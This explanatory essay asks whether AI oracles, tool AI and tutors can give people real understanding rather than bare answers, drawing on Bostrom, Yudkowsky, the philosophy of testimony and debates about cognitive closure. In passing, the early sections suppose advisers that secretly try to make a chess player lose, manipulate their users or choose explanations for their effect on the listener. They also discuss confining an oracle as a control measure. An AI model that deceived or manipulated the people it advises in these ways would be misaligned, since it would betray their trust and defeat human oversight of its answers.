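# Can AI advisers make people understand what they could not grasp on their own?

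## What is the difference between getting an answer and understanding it?

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence that acts on the world only by answering questions. People read its answers and decide what to do. The name comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to the LessWrong wiki's entry *Oracle AI*. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people kept reinventing the idea. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) later examined at length how people might control such a system.

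Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares oracles with other kinds of AI. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next one, while a sovereign pursues its objectives in the world without waiting for commands. *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014), a reading guide to the book, repeats Bostrom's example that even a pocket calculator is a narrow oracle.

Several other AI designs are related to the oracle. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool AI", using Google Maps as his example. Under his definition, quoted in *Tools versus agents*, the system first calculates which action would score highest on some measure, given the data. It then summarises that calculation for a person, including the likely intermediate effects and the other actions that scored well. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the action. Karnofsky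 stressed in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) that a tool has no wants and displays its conclusions openly. The AI tutor is another related design. *Preparing for superintelligent AI tutors*, a project note from the MIT Media Lab's alumni site, proposes using a model to teach people tasks at which it outperforms them, with chess as an obvious candidate.

The most developed recent version is the Scientist AI of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at the nonprofit LawZero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the first design, in which one part generates theories that explain the data and another uses them to answer questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that returns the probability that a statement is true. Its training rewards it for explaining a fixed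 body of data and never for the effects of its answers. All these systems are advisers that inform, explain or teach, while people make the decisions.

Oracles are attractive because they can influence the world only through their users, as *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) puts it, so a person stands between every answer and every act. Armstrong (2013) added a political argument in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. Libertarians and communists would disagree about which values to build into an AI that acts by itself, but they would agree that a safe oracle is one that stays confined and answers accurately. Whether oracles would be safe is less certain. Armstrong counted manipulation of the user and dependence on the machine among the dangers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) excludes deliberate misuse and honest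 mistakes from its safety case, and *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) still treats how well anyone could build such an oracle as an open question.

The hope also assumes that the user can judge some of the advice. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) imagines a chess player with a stronger adviser that may be secretly trying to make the player lose. The adviser is likely enough to be hostile that the player does better ignoring all its advice than following all of it. Such an adviser helps only if the player can tell some good suggestions from bad ones. A person who can only accept or ignore a machine's proposals, without being able to judge them, adds little beyond formal approval.

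Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, argued that the difficult part is Karnofsky's second step, the user-friendly summary. Suppose that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, tells you that you will lose the game unless you move a pawn. You ask why, and the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations, each ending in a position scored by a formula. After a dozen such answers, you will ask for plans that people can understand. Yudkowsky expected trouble there too, because a program that selects explanations by their effect on the listener may aim at the wrong effect. Yudkowsky also admitted making little progress on stating precisely what people gain when a human approves a machine's suggestion.

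Some safety measures make it harder for an AI to help people understand its answers. Armstrong considered restricting an oracle to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", so that it would need much longer to persuade anyone of anything. But this would also limit its ability to explain. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an extreme case, a system that safely reports that a theorem has a proof in set theory and nothing else. Its editors could not see how to use such a system to save the world.

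### Four things an adviser can give

An adviser may give a person a true answer, a conviction, a certificate or understanding. The question of whether 2^11 − 1, or 2047, is prime (divisible only by 1 and itself) shows how these differ.

An adviser tells you that 2047 is not prime. This is true, and if you accept it because you trust the adviser, you believe it on testimony. You can repeat it and act on it, but if somebody denies it, you can defend it only by pointing to the adviser.

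Conviction is being sure, and people can be sure of a falsehood as easily as of a truth. For example, 2^2 − 1, 2^3 − 1, 2^5 − 1 and 2^7 − 1 are 3, 7, 31 and 127, all of them prime. The next prime exponent is 11, and many people would be persuaded by the pattern that 2^11 − 1, or 2047, is also prime, but it equals 23 × 89. An adviser can produce conviction through a long record of correct answers, which is at least a reason to believe it, or merely by sounding fluent and confident.

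Now the adviser adds that 2047 = 23 × 89. This is a certificate, which is information supplied with an answer that lets the receiver check it. Anyone who can multiply can check this one in a minute, and after that they don't have to rely on the adviser's honesty or competence. But the two factors don't show how the adviser found them, and they don't help with the next number of the same kind.

To help someone understand the answer, the adviser has to supply something more general. Whenever p is prime, every prime factor of 2^p − 1 leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. The prime factors of 2^11 − 1, which is 2047, must therefore be among 12, 23, 34, 45 and so on. If 2047 is not prime, it has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which is a little over 45. Of those four candidates only 23 is prime, so dividing 2047 by 23 is enough to settle whether 2047 is prime.

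The reason for the rule takes a few steps:

1. Let q be a prime that divides 2^p − 1. Divide 2, 4, 8, 16 and the further powers of 2 by q, and write down the remainders. Because q divides 2^p − 1, the power 2^p leaves remainder 1.
2. Once a remainder of 1 appears, the sequence starts again from 2. The remainders thus run in a cycle, and the length of the cycle must divide p. Since p is prime, the length is either 1 or p.
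3. A length of 1 would mean that 2 itself leaves remainder 1, so that q divides 1, which is impossible. The length is p.
4. By a theorem of Pierre de Fermat, 2^(q − 1) also leaves remainder 1 when q is an odd prime. The length of the cycle must therefore divide q − 1 as well. So p divides q − 1, and q leaves remainder 1 when divided by p.

For q = 23 the remainders are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, eleven in all.

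Someone who has followed this can apply the method to other numbers on their own. For 2^23 − 1, or 8,388,607, the first two candidates are 24 and 47. The first is even, but the second is prime and divides the number, since 47 × 178,481 = 8,388,607. The same person can show that 2^13 − 1, or 8191, is prime, because only 53 and 79 need testing and neither divides it.

The rule narrows down which divisors to try, but it does not explain why the first prime candidate works for both 11 and 23. The reason is that if p is a prime larger than 3 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, and 2p + 1 is also prime, then 2p + 1 divides 2^p − 1. A person who knows this can tell without testing that 167 divides 2^83 − 1, a number of 25 digits. An adviser may therefore give someone a good deal of understanding without giving all there is.

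### What counts as understanding

The distinction is old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some scholars of ancient philosophy think that *episteme*, the Greek word usually translated as "knowledge", is often closer to "understanding". On Julia Annas's reading of Plato, a person with *episteme* grasps a subject systematically rather than merely possessing various truths about it. On Jonathan Lear's reading of Aristotle, *episteme* of a thing requires grasping its cause or explanation. Grimm (2009), in *Understanding*, describes a similar view among philosophers of science, that scientists want more than a stock of true beliefs.

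Philosophers disagree about what understanding is. Christoph Kelp sorts them into two camps. "Explanationists" hold that to understand why planes fly is to know a correct explanation of why they fly, while "manipulationists" hold that understanding is a kind of ability. Philosophers have had enough trouble with the word "grasping" that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* devotes a section to it.

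To judge an adviser, we only need to look at what a person who understands can do, whichever side is right about what understanding essentially is. Here, understanding means grasping why something is the case well enough to explain it, predict what would change it and apply it to new cases. Philosophers disagree about whether an adviser can produce that just by telling people things.

An advantage of this definition is that we can test whether someone meets it. A transfer test gives a person new cases to solve without help. If you have only memorised 23 × 89, you won't be able to answer the question about 2^23 − 1. But the test works only if the cases are well chosen. A student who has learned the remainder rule by heart, without seeing the reason for it, will find 47 as quickly as someone who understands the rule.

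A better question for that student is what happens with 2^9 − 1, which is 511, or 7 × 73. The factor 7 leaves remainder 7 when divided by 9, so the rule fails. A student who knows only the rule may well apply it anyway, but one who knows the reason can predict the failure, because the argument depends on p being prime and 9 is not. With 9, the cycle of remainders can have length 3 as well as 1 or 9, and for the factor 7 it does have length 3, since 2^3 is 8, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7. To find out whether a person knows why a method works, one has to change something the method depends on, because new cases that look just like the old ones only test whether the person can repeat it.

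It also matters whether somebody understands the result, how the machine reached it, or the machine itself, including its training, its typical errors and any tendency to mislead. The remainder rule concerns the result. A program might have found 23 by trying 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on until something divided 2047. A complete log of that search would accurately show how the program found the factor, but the reader would learn nothing from it about why factors of such numbers have the form they do. *Preparing for superintelligent AI tutors* draws a similar line when it lists finding faults in a model, certifying its behaviour and using it as a tutor among the separate uses of explanations.

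The line between getting an answer and understanding it can blur. Bengio and colleagues' system can return a probability along with the intermediate statements it used to estimate it, which the researchers compare to a proof sketch. These statements show part of how the system reached its estimate, and a reader may learn from them why the result holds. But they may not teach the reader much, since a statement can improve an estimate without helping anyone understand the result. For AI advisers to enlarge human understanding, people need to understand the result, and they can understand a theorem without knowing how the machine that found it works.

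### Why people fail to grasp something

A person may fail a transfer test for at least three reasons. One is that the explanation was bad. For example, "The order of 2 modulo q is p, hence p divides q − 1" is a correct and nearly complete proof of the remainder rule, but it is useless to a reader who has never seen "order" used in this sense. A few more sentences would fix the explanation.

Sometimes the explanation would take too long. Every line in Deep Blue's search tree is a sequence of ordinary chess moves that a beginner could play through on a board, but a billion lines at one per second, without sleep, would take almost 32 years. A shorter account would help if one exists, but it would leave things out. Grace considers an AI that previews its plans for the future to a person before acting. Their conversation can cover only a tiny part of that future, so the person will notice a subtle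 flaw only if the AI knows enough to point it out.

The remaining possibility is that a person's mind cannot understand the thing at all, even with more time and a better teacher. A dog cannot learn what a prime number is, however patiently someone teaches it, and some philosophers suspect that people are equally unable to understand certain truths. This condition is called cognitive closure, and it means that a mind's make-up prevents it from forming the concepts that a truth requires.

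These cases can look the same from the outside, because in each one the person listens, tries the new problem and gets it wrong. If a second explanation succeeds, the person was evidently capable of understanding the matter all along. If it fails too, any of the three reasons may still explain why.

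## Can understanding be passed on by telling?

Most philosophers accept that a speaker can pass on knowledge by testimony to a hearer who trusts them. If a colleague knows that today's meeting is off and tells you so, and you have no reason to doubt it, you know it too. Philosophers disagree about whether a speaker can pass on understanding in the same way. An AI adviser mostly works by telling people things, so the answer affects how much it could teach them.

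Hazlett (2025), in *Understanding and Testimony*, uses the term "testimonial understanding pessimism" for the view that testimony cannot transmit understanding in the way it transmits knowledge of facts, though it may help in other ways. Hazlett finds the idea in Plato's *Theaetetus*, where a jury relies on hearsay about something only an eyewitness could know and reaches the right verdict without *episteme*.

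Among modern philosophers, Linda Zagzebski and Alison Hills doubt that understanding can be passed on by telling. Boyd (2017), in *Testifying Understanding*, quotes Zagzebski's view that a good teacher can at most recreate the conditions that produce understanding and hope that the student acquires it. In the standard example, from Duncan Pritchard, a parent tells a young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy knows the cause, but he has no idea how wiring could start a fire, so he does not understand why the house burned down. Hazlett doubts that the example separates knowledge from understanding neatly, since someone in the boy's position could just as naturally say that they don't really *know* why it burned down.

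Suppose a warehouse collapses, and an engineer tells you it fell because someone had removed the braces that held its tall steel columns in place halfway up. You believe the engineer, so you know the cause. But the braces carried none of the roof's weight, so you can't see why removing them would matter. You couldn't say whether thicker columns would have saved the building, or whether the warehouse next door is in danger.

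The engineer then explains that a tall, thin column usually fails by bowing sideways, long before the load crushes the steel. The load at which it bows is inversely proportional to the square of its unsupported length. A brace halfway up halves that length, so the column can carry four times as much. If each column could bear 40 tonnes with the brace, it could bear only 10 without it, and a roof that put 15 tonnes on each column would come down. You can feel the effect by pressing down on an upright plastic ruler, first alone and then while someone holds its middle still. Someone who understands this can work out that two braces, at one third and two thirds of the height, would have raised the limit to 90 tonnes. They can also predict that braces would do little for a short, thick column, which fails by crushing.

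### The hearer's own effort

Pritchard holds that understanding is an achievement, meaning a success that comes from ability and either overcomes a significant obstacle or takes considerable skill. Knowledge can be easier to get. In an example Pritchard takes from Jennifer Lackey, a tourist called Jenny gets off a train in Chicago and asks the first adult she sees the way to the Sears Tower. She learns where it is, but the passer-by deserves most of the credit. A pessimist would say that nobody could give Jenny an understanding of the warehouse's collapse by telling her about it, because she would have to work out for herself how the facts fit together.

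Boyd answers that some understanding is easy. If you hear that you play the video game Pong by moving the paddle to hit the square, you understand the game at once. What is easy also depends on the hearer. A second structural engineer would need to hear only that the warehouse's braces were gone, because this engineer already grasps the relevant connections. Boyd adds that something easy can still be an achievement. A long putt is easy for Tiger Woods, but it shows a skill that took years to build.

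Other critics point out that gaining knowledge from testimony can be hard work. The hearer must have the right concepts, work out what the speaker means and judge whether the speaker is competent and sincere. Tanigawa (2025), in *Can Understanding Be Transmitted by Testimony?*, quotes Federica Malfatti's objection that the argument from effort uses biased examples, comparing easy cases of knowledge with hard cases of understanding. Grimm (2019), in *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*, likewise holds that knowledge and understanding are each sometimes easy and sometimes hard to pass on.

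The argument from effort therefore fails as a general rule. But Boyd's examples give only limited support to the hope that an adviser could extend human understanding, because the second engineer already understood columns and lacked only a fact. Boyd accepts that when a person finds a subject difficult, testimony may do no more than prepare them to understand it.

### Understanding as an ability

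Hills describes grasping a connection as having it under one's control, and lists six abilities this involves. If you understand that the warehouse fell because its braces were missing, you can follow someone else's explanation of why it fell and explain it in your own words. You can infer the collapse from the missing braces, and you can find the right explanation when you hear of the collapse. You can also do these last two things in similar cases.

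Abilities usually come from practice. Malfatti (2019), in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, illustrates the pessimist's point with a penalty kick. You may believe everything a coach tells you about striking the ball, but you won't learn to score without practising.

Hazlett replies that the abilities result from understanding and are not part of it. You can say what would have saved the warehouse *because* you understand why it fell. A speaker might still transmit understanding even if it requires something that no speaker can transmit. For example, you need the concept of a brace to know that the braces were missing. Testimony cannot give you that concept, but a speaker can pass on the knowledge to anyone who has the concept. Hazlett gives a similar answer to those who think that understanding requires an "a-ha" feeling. When a driver realises that the car is straining because the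 parking brake is on, the feeling follows the realisation.

Some abilities need no practice either. Hazlett's example is the chef Jacques Pépin's method for testing how done meat is, which you can use on your next steak. If you touch your thumb lightly with your index finger, the muscle below the thumb feels like rare meat. If you add the middle finger, it feels like medium rare.

People who are told a rule may be able to use it without being able to say when it holds. For example, anyone who can do arithmetic can learn from one sentence that doubling a slender column's unsupported length cuts its load limit to a quarter, and can apply the rule to another column. But like the student who knew the remainder rule only by heart, they may also apply it where it fails, such as to a short, thick column.

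### Seeing for oneself

Another argument, suggested by Plato's jury, is that trusting a source is different from seeing how things are. Zagzebski describes understanding as direct awareness of its object. But an engineer who only reads about the warehouse's fall may understand perfectly well why it fell, while someone who watched it may have no idea. Hazlett makes the same point about historical events and microphysical processes, which people understand without observing them first-hand.

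Zagzebski also observes that understanding often relies on maps, diagrams and models, whereas testimony seems to deliver one statement at a time. Hazlett calls this picture of testimony too simple. Speakers also show things, tell stories and explain with analogies, questions and objections. A speaker at Oxford's Jowett Society (2022) similarly argued that narrative testimony can communicate understanding. An engineer who hands you a ruler and tells you where to press is also explaining, and you learn more this way than from a bare sentence about columns.

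A pessimist may object that once you have the ruler in your hand, you are no longer taking anyone's word. Hazlett proposes three signs that a hearer is relying on testimony. The hearer would give up the belief if they discovered that the speaker was not credible, may refer anyone who challenges the belief to the speaker for further support, and may blame the speaker if the belief turns out to be wrong. Hazlett argues that all three can be present when someone learns from an explanation.

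People who learn from an explanation see some of the connections for themselves and take others on trust. In the warehouse example, if the engineer turned out to be an impostor, you would doubt the exact factor of four and perhaps the missing braces, but you would still know that a ruler is harder to bend when someone holds its middle.

Tanigawa defends pessimism without appealing to effort. Tanigawa argues that knowledge needs objective justification, a reliable link to the truth, while understanding needs subjective justification, which means that a belief must make sense by the person's own standards. Successful testimony gives the hearer the reliable link, but whether the claim also makes sense to them depends on what they already know and can do. This covers the second engineer, who understood easily but drew on years of training. The contrast is not entirely sharp, because even knowledge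 passes only to hearers who have the necessary concepts, but understanding requires much more of the hearer.

Gordon (2016), in *Social epistemology and the acquisition of understanding*, illustrates this difference between knowledge and understanding. Suppose that a speaker understands a subject, and that a hearer believes everything the speaker says about it and has no reason for doubt. The hearer may still fail to understand the subject, as students in lectures often do. Gordon, as an undergraduate, trusted a professor's accurate account of Donald Davidson's theory of the mind but understood it only after going home and drawing diagrams. The parallel principle, that a hearer in this position gains the speaker's knowledge, is plausible enough that critics need odd cases to refute it, such as Lackey's man who is so infatuated with a neighbour that he would believe her whatever the evidence.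 None of the replies to the pessimists removes this difference.

Malfatti (2019), in *On Understanding and Testimony*, treats understanding as a matter of fit. A new fact may fail to fit a person's other beliefs because they could not have derived it, because it contradicts something they believe, or because it connects with nothing else. To understand the fact, they have to rearrange their beliefs until it fits, and a true explanation may not be enough for that. Malfatti borrows an example in which an angel tells Isaac Newton that gravity is an effect of curved space-time and not a force. Newton believes the angel but lacks the mathematics to use the information.

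Sometimes the hearer also has to give up a belief. A history student who thinks Louis XVI had absolute power will be puzzled to hear that he was executed after a regular trial, because the student thinks an absolute king is the source of the law. Likewise, a person who assumes that only the weight-bearing parts keep a warehouse standing must drop that assumption before the engineer's explanation can help.

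### What counts as transmitting

Part of the dispute is about the word "transmit". According to Tanigawa, Malfatti (2020), in *Can Testimony Transmit Understanding?*, distinguishes two senses of it. In the strict sense, the hearer depends wholly on the speaker, who gets all the credit. Understanding can't be transmitted in this sense, but neither can most knowledge. In the liberal sense, the speaker's words need only play a strong and prominent part in causing the result, and nothing rules out transmitting understanding. Tanigawa accepts the liberal sense but is still pessimistic about how transmitting understanding compares with transmitting knowledge.

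Refuting the arguments against transmission does not show that transmission happens. Eric Gilbertson's reply to Malfatti, listed in the University of Innsbruck's *Publications of Federica Malfatti*, addresses this problem.

Greco (2018), in *Education and the Transmission of Understanding*, argues that understanding can be passed on by telling. Greco follows Aristotle in treating understanding as systematic knowledge of causes, and widens "causes" to include other kinds of dependence, such as logical relations and the relation of parts to wholes. If testimony can transmit knowledge of one such relation, a course of lectures can transmit knowledge of a whole system of them. Greco thinks the pessimists have instead noticed that the best teaching also trains students to produce knowledge for themselves. Chemistry students, for example, run experiments mainly to learn how to run them, rather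 than to find out the results.

Gordon's example is awkward for Greco, because students can accept every statement in a lecture, including those about how the parts connect, and still miss the connections. Greco could answer that such students believe the sentences are true without grasping what they mean, and so lack systematic knowledge as well as understanding. But then systematic knowledge is about as hard to transmit as the pessimists think understanding is.

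The two sides largely agree that, in a classroom, a good explanation helps, but a listener who lacks the concepts can at most learn to repeat it. Whatever we mean by "transmit", people may believe an AI adviser's explanation without understanding it.

### Moral advice

Few people mind taking an engineer's word about columns, but taking someone's word on a moral question seems worse. Suppose you ask a friend whether you may lie to a dying relative about a family quarrel. The friend says it would be wrong, and you obey without understanding why. You may have done the right thing, but you can't justify it to anyone, and you won't know what to do in a slightly different case.

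Hills attributes the problem with relying on moral testimony to a lack of understanding. According to Boyd, Hills rejects the bolder view that nobody can gain moral knowledge from testimony, because it leads either to scepticism about moral knowledge or to an implausible account of testimony. You can know from a friend's testimony that a lie is wrong and still not grasp why.

When you take an engineer's word that a building will stay up, you lack the same kind of grasp as when you take someone's word on a moral question, so something must explain why the lack matters more in the moral case. A plausible explanation is that we mainly want the building to stay up, whereas we expect people to act on moral reasons they accept as their own. Some philosophers add that moral understanding involves emotions and motives, which no speaker can transmit. Hazlett does not settle the matter, setting aside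 moral understanding, along with religious and mathematical understanding, as raising further questions. Croce (2020), in *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity*, considers the issue still open and urges philosophers to stop using it to support their favourite accounts of moral understanding.

The complaint applies mainly to verdicts given without reasons. A friend gives you reasons to weigh by pointing out what your relative would want to know and could still do about the quarrel. An AI adviser could do the same.

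### Must the speaker understand?

In *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, Malfatti imagines a teacher whose students come to understand something she does not. Lilith, who teaches science, privately denies that human activity is warming the planet. When the principal asks her to give a seminar on climate change, she reads the right reports and explains the accepted theory without mentioning her doubts. Her students assume she believes it, and they come to understand why temperatures are rising. On Malfatti's account, Lilith understands the theory but not the warming itself, because she rejects the explanation.

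Malfatti extends the story to answer a possible objection, that Lilith merely relays what climate scientists understand. In the extended version, Lilith is the first to work out that warming could explain a surge of rats in southern India by killing off the cats that hunted them. She is right, and her students become the first people to understand the surge.

The example supports a limited conclusion, because all Lilith lacks is belief in the theory. She can still reason with it, make predictions from it and answer questions about it. Malfatti therefore claims only that teachers can pass on understanding of a phenomenon without having it themselves if they understand the theory that explains it.

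Malfatti (2025), in *ChatGPT, Education, and Understanding*, concludes that a good teacher need not be sincere. This conclusion depends on Lilith, the insincere teacher in the paper's story, having a stable disposition to teach what experts take the best evidence to support. If she would teach whatever the principal wanted, she would be a poor source even when she happened to be right. An insincere AI adviser would have to meet the same condition, and its users might have no way of telling whether it did.

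*Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems* asks whether AI systems that lack knowledge and understanding could still produce them in users. Recent papers differ on how to describe such systems. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) treats language models as reliable channels that carry information people have already justified but have no access to the reasons behind it. This description is a better fit for a system that restates textbooks than for one that finds new results. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) ties assertion to the ability to be a cooperative speaker, but allows that AI systems may transmit knowledge in a different way.

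*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) challenges the assumption that language models understand nothing. At the highest of the three levels of understanding it describes, a model stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact internal procedure that connects them. Such a model might have something like the rule about columns rather than just a list of collapsed buildings. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that it is not enough to ask whether AI systems as a class understand. A doctor who consults a model about a perplexing case has to decide how far to trust that particular system's answer.

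Malfatti argues that if understanding were only a matter of knowing a correct explanation, a version of ChatGPT tuned for accuracy could supply it. But if understanding also requires a well-ordered set of beliefs, a teacher needs what Malfatti calls epistemic empathy, the ability to see how things look from a student's position without adopting the student's view.

In Malfatti's example, a student sees flamingos at Lake Constance and supposes that they escaped from a zoo. The teacher works out that the student thinks the lake is too cold for wild flamingos, and points out that they are both standing there in shirts in mid-November. Researchers can test whether a language model can find and correct a learner's mistaken assumption in this way, without first deciding whether the model understands anything.

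## Are some things beyond any human's understanding?

A teacher who knows what is confusing a student can often clear up the confusion. But if people are cognitively closed to certain truths, meaning that human minds are unable to understand them, no teacher could help. People might also fail to understand something because it is too big, even though every part of it is simple.

### Minds that lack the concepts

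In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argues for cognitive closure, the idea that some things may be beyond what a given kind of mind can grasp. He compares people with animals. A monkey can grasp things that a rat cannot, and people can grasp things that a monkey cannot, such as what an electron is. Electrons are real even though monkeys can't conceive of them. Minds are products of biology, like bodies, and each kind has its own strengths and limits, so McGinn sees no reason to expect that human minds can grasp everything.

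A closed mind might still notice that it is missing something. McGinn imagines a mind that works as David Hume thought human minds work, forming ideas only by copying what it has perceived. It could never form the concept of an atom, so it could never explain why ice melts. But it might see that melting needs an explanation, and stay puzzled forever. McGinn believes people are in this situation with consciousness. He thinks some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experience, but that people cannot find this property by looking inward or by studying the brain from outside.

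In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (2014) calls it a truism, for anyone who accepts modern biology, that human understanding has limits. The genes that let an embryo grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings, and Chomsky expects that what lets people understand some things likewise keeps them from understanding others. Rats never learn to run a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers, however much training they get, and people need instruments to match the navigation of ants and bees. Chomsky calls a question a "problem" for a species that is equipped to solve it and a "mystery" for one that isn't, so a mystery for one species may be easy for another.

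Jerry Fodor's version of the argument does not depend on evolution. In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) summarise it as the claim that every finite thinking system has some built-in structure that restricts what it can represent, so there are bound to be thoughts that people are "unequipped to think". An AI would have such limits too, though perhaps different ones. Fodor (1983) suspected that human thought itself might be beyond investigation. Psychologists had made almost no progress in studying it, and he feared that they could understand only the mind's more specialised systems.

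The limits of human understanding depend partly on whether people can acquire new concepts. Fodor argued that they cannot, because all their concepts are innate. In *The Brain and its Boundaries* (1991), a review of a book by McGinn, the philosopher Daniel Dennett remarked that on this view Aristotle had the concept of an aeroplane but never used it. If Fodor were right, an adviser could only activate concepts its listener already had. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (2025) uses ideas from computer science and information theory to argue that people do, in an important sense, learn new concepts. That removes one reason to think the human stock of concepts is fixed, but there may still be some concepts that people cannot learn.

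### Are people universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch holds that people are "universal explainers". According to DYEL's *Universal explainers*, this means that any human mind, given enough time and the right knowledge, can understand any explanation that any other human mind can. On this view, people differ in speed and memory but not in what they could eventually understand. This version compares people only with one another, so it leaves open whether there are explanations that no human could follow.

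A review of Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* on the website Fourmilab states the claim more boldly, saying that humans can in principle explain everything, either by guessing and criticising their guesses or by building the tools they need. The review counts "intellectually transcendent" descendants among the possible tools. But if understanding something takes cleverer descendants, it is beyond people as they are now. Deutsch himself, in an interview with Conversations with Tyler, describes the universe as comprehensible but impossible to understand fully.

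The model for this kind of universality is the general-purpose computer, which can run any program if it has enough time and memory. An adding machine can only add. Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals may be limited like an adding machine, while people resemble the general-purpose computer. If so, the step from chimpanzee to human was unlike the other steps, and we can infer little about our own limits from those of chimpanzees.

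A person with enough paper and patience can carry out the steps of any program, including an AI's, but that is different from understanding them. For example, Édouard Lucas and Derrick Lehmer devised a test for whether 2^p − 1 is prime, where p is an odd prime. The test starts with 4. Each step squares the current number, subtracts 2, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 2^p − 1. If the remainder is 0 after p − 2 steps, 2^p − 1 is prime, and otherwise it is not.

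For 2^5 − 1, which is 31, the three rounds give 14, 8 and 0, so 31 is prime. For 2^11 − 1, which is 2047, the nine rounds give 14, 194, 788, 701, 119, 1877, 240, 282 and 1736, so 2047 is not prime. Anyone who can do long division can get these answers without knowing why the test starts with 4 or what the zero has to do with primes. The test also does not give the factors of 2047, which are 23 and 89.

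So the universality of computers does not establish that people are universal explainers. Deutsch's argument also requires that people can break every explanation into pieces small enough to grasp and then reassemble them. This works for much of mathematics, including the four steps behind the remainder rule for factors of 2^p − 1. But no theorem guarantees that it always works, and a person can hold only a few pieces in mind at once.

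Chomsky replies to Deutsch that something infinite can still have limits. English has infinitely many sentences, but none of them is Greek. The integers are also infinite, but they don't include most real numbers, such as the square root of 2. The integers are the better example, since translators can say in English most of what anyone has said in Greek. Chomsky shows that people could keep finding better explanations for ever and still never reach some truths.

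The comparison with chimpanzees partly assumes what it is meant to prove. It shows that some minds have limits they can't see past, but it applies to people only if they haven't crossed a threshold that Deutsch says they have crossed. The comparison with computers has the same fault, because it assumes that people have crossed the threshold. Chomsky's point about growth and Fodor's point about finite systems don't rely on either comparison. They make it plausible that human thought has some limit, but they don't establish whether anything that matters to people lies beyond it.

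Dennett also points out that a monkey can understand neither a question about electrons nor its answer, and it "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". People do understand many of the questions they can't answer. Dennett therefore challenges McGinn to name a creature that definitely understands some question but could never understand the answer. McGinn's Humean mind would qualify, but it is imaginary. McGinn also mentions children, but they can come to understand the answers as they grow up.

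Dennett adds that if people can parse every sentence of their language, as Chomsky and Fodor believe, they should be able to understand the sentences that state the answers. But the boy whose parents told him that faulty wiring burned the house down could parse their sentence without understanding how faulty wiring starts a fire. Dennett also assumes that each answer fits into sentences short enough for someone to read.

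There is another reason to be careful with comparisons to animals. People cannot explain ethics to a dog, but they can teach it what they want it to do in the house, and a fish could not. A more intelligent creature has more to explain, but it may also be better at explaining. Nobody knows which would matter more between an advanced AI and a human.

### What tools and other people add

Dennett accepts that some things may be forever beyond us, but objects to judging this by what the brain can do unaided. Few people could do long division without pencil and paper, let alone calculus. Boudry and colleagues illustrate the mistake with a story about alien anthropologists who visit the Earth 40,000 years ago. They observe that human brains evolved among slow, medium-sized objects in weak gravity, and conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time. Human biology has changed little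 since then, but people now understand curved space-time well enough to account for it in satellite navigation.

The story is a good reason to distrust anyone who infers the limits of our understanding from our evolutionary past, but it doesn't show that there are no limits. The history of science records strange ideas that people eventually mastered, but any concepts that nobody ever formed would be missing from it.

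Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn confuses being unable ever to arrive at the true theory of something with having the true theory but being unable to grasp it intuitively. His evidence is that the link between brain and experience bewilders us, which bears only on intuitive grasp. The feeling of understanding is also a poor guide to whether a theory is true, since astronomers once had a good grasp of a false theory that put the Earth at the centre of the universe.

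Boudry and colleagues use the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, to show how much people can do without a mental picture. A square has 4 corners and 4 edges. Dragging it at right angles to itself sweeps out a cube. The cube has two copies of the square's corners, one at each end of the drag, which makes 8. It also has two copies of the square's edges, plus one edge traced by each moving corner, which makes 12. Dragging the cube in a fourth direction, at right angles to the other three, produces a tesseract, which by the same reasoning has 16 corners and 2 × 12 + 8 = 32 edges.

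Nobody can picture that last drag. But if you followed the reasoning, you can work out that the five-dimensional version has 32 corners and 80 edges, and you can say why. That meets the definition of understanding used here, so people can understand some things they can't picture. The person who runs the Lucas–Lehmer test by rote shows that having an accurate theory is not enough for understanding. An adviser that gave people a correct theory they could only calculate with would leave them in the same position.

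People can move from calculating to understanding, though. According to Boudry and colleagues, beginners in quantum mechanics have to trust the mathematics and calculate even trivial results, while experts can often tell what sort of answer to expect before they calculate and spot answers that look wrong. Metaphors help people develop this understanding. Students first picture the atom as a small solar system, learn where the picture fails, and replace it with a better one. The solar system itself was once hard to imagine, and Newton explained orbits by describing a cannonball fired from the top of a very high mountain. A new notation can also help. Physicists can describe quantum states with "Wigner functions" instead of the usual vectors, which gives the same predictions but suggests different ways of thinking about a problem.

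Boudry and colleagues therefore expect any limit to be more like a swamp than a wall. Progress would become slower and more expensive, but it would never have to stop. They also think that anyone who claims to have found a wall bears a heavy burden of proof. To show that consciousness is a permanent mystery, McGinn would have to show that no possible combination of tools, present or future, could bring people any closer to understanding it, which seems to require already knowing a lot about consciousness.

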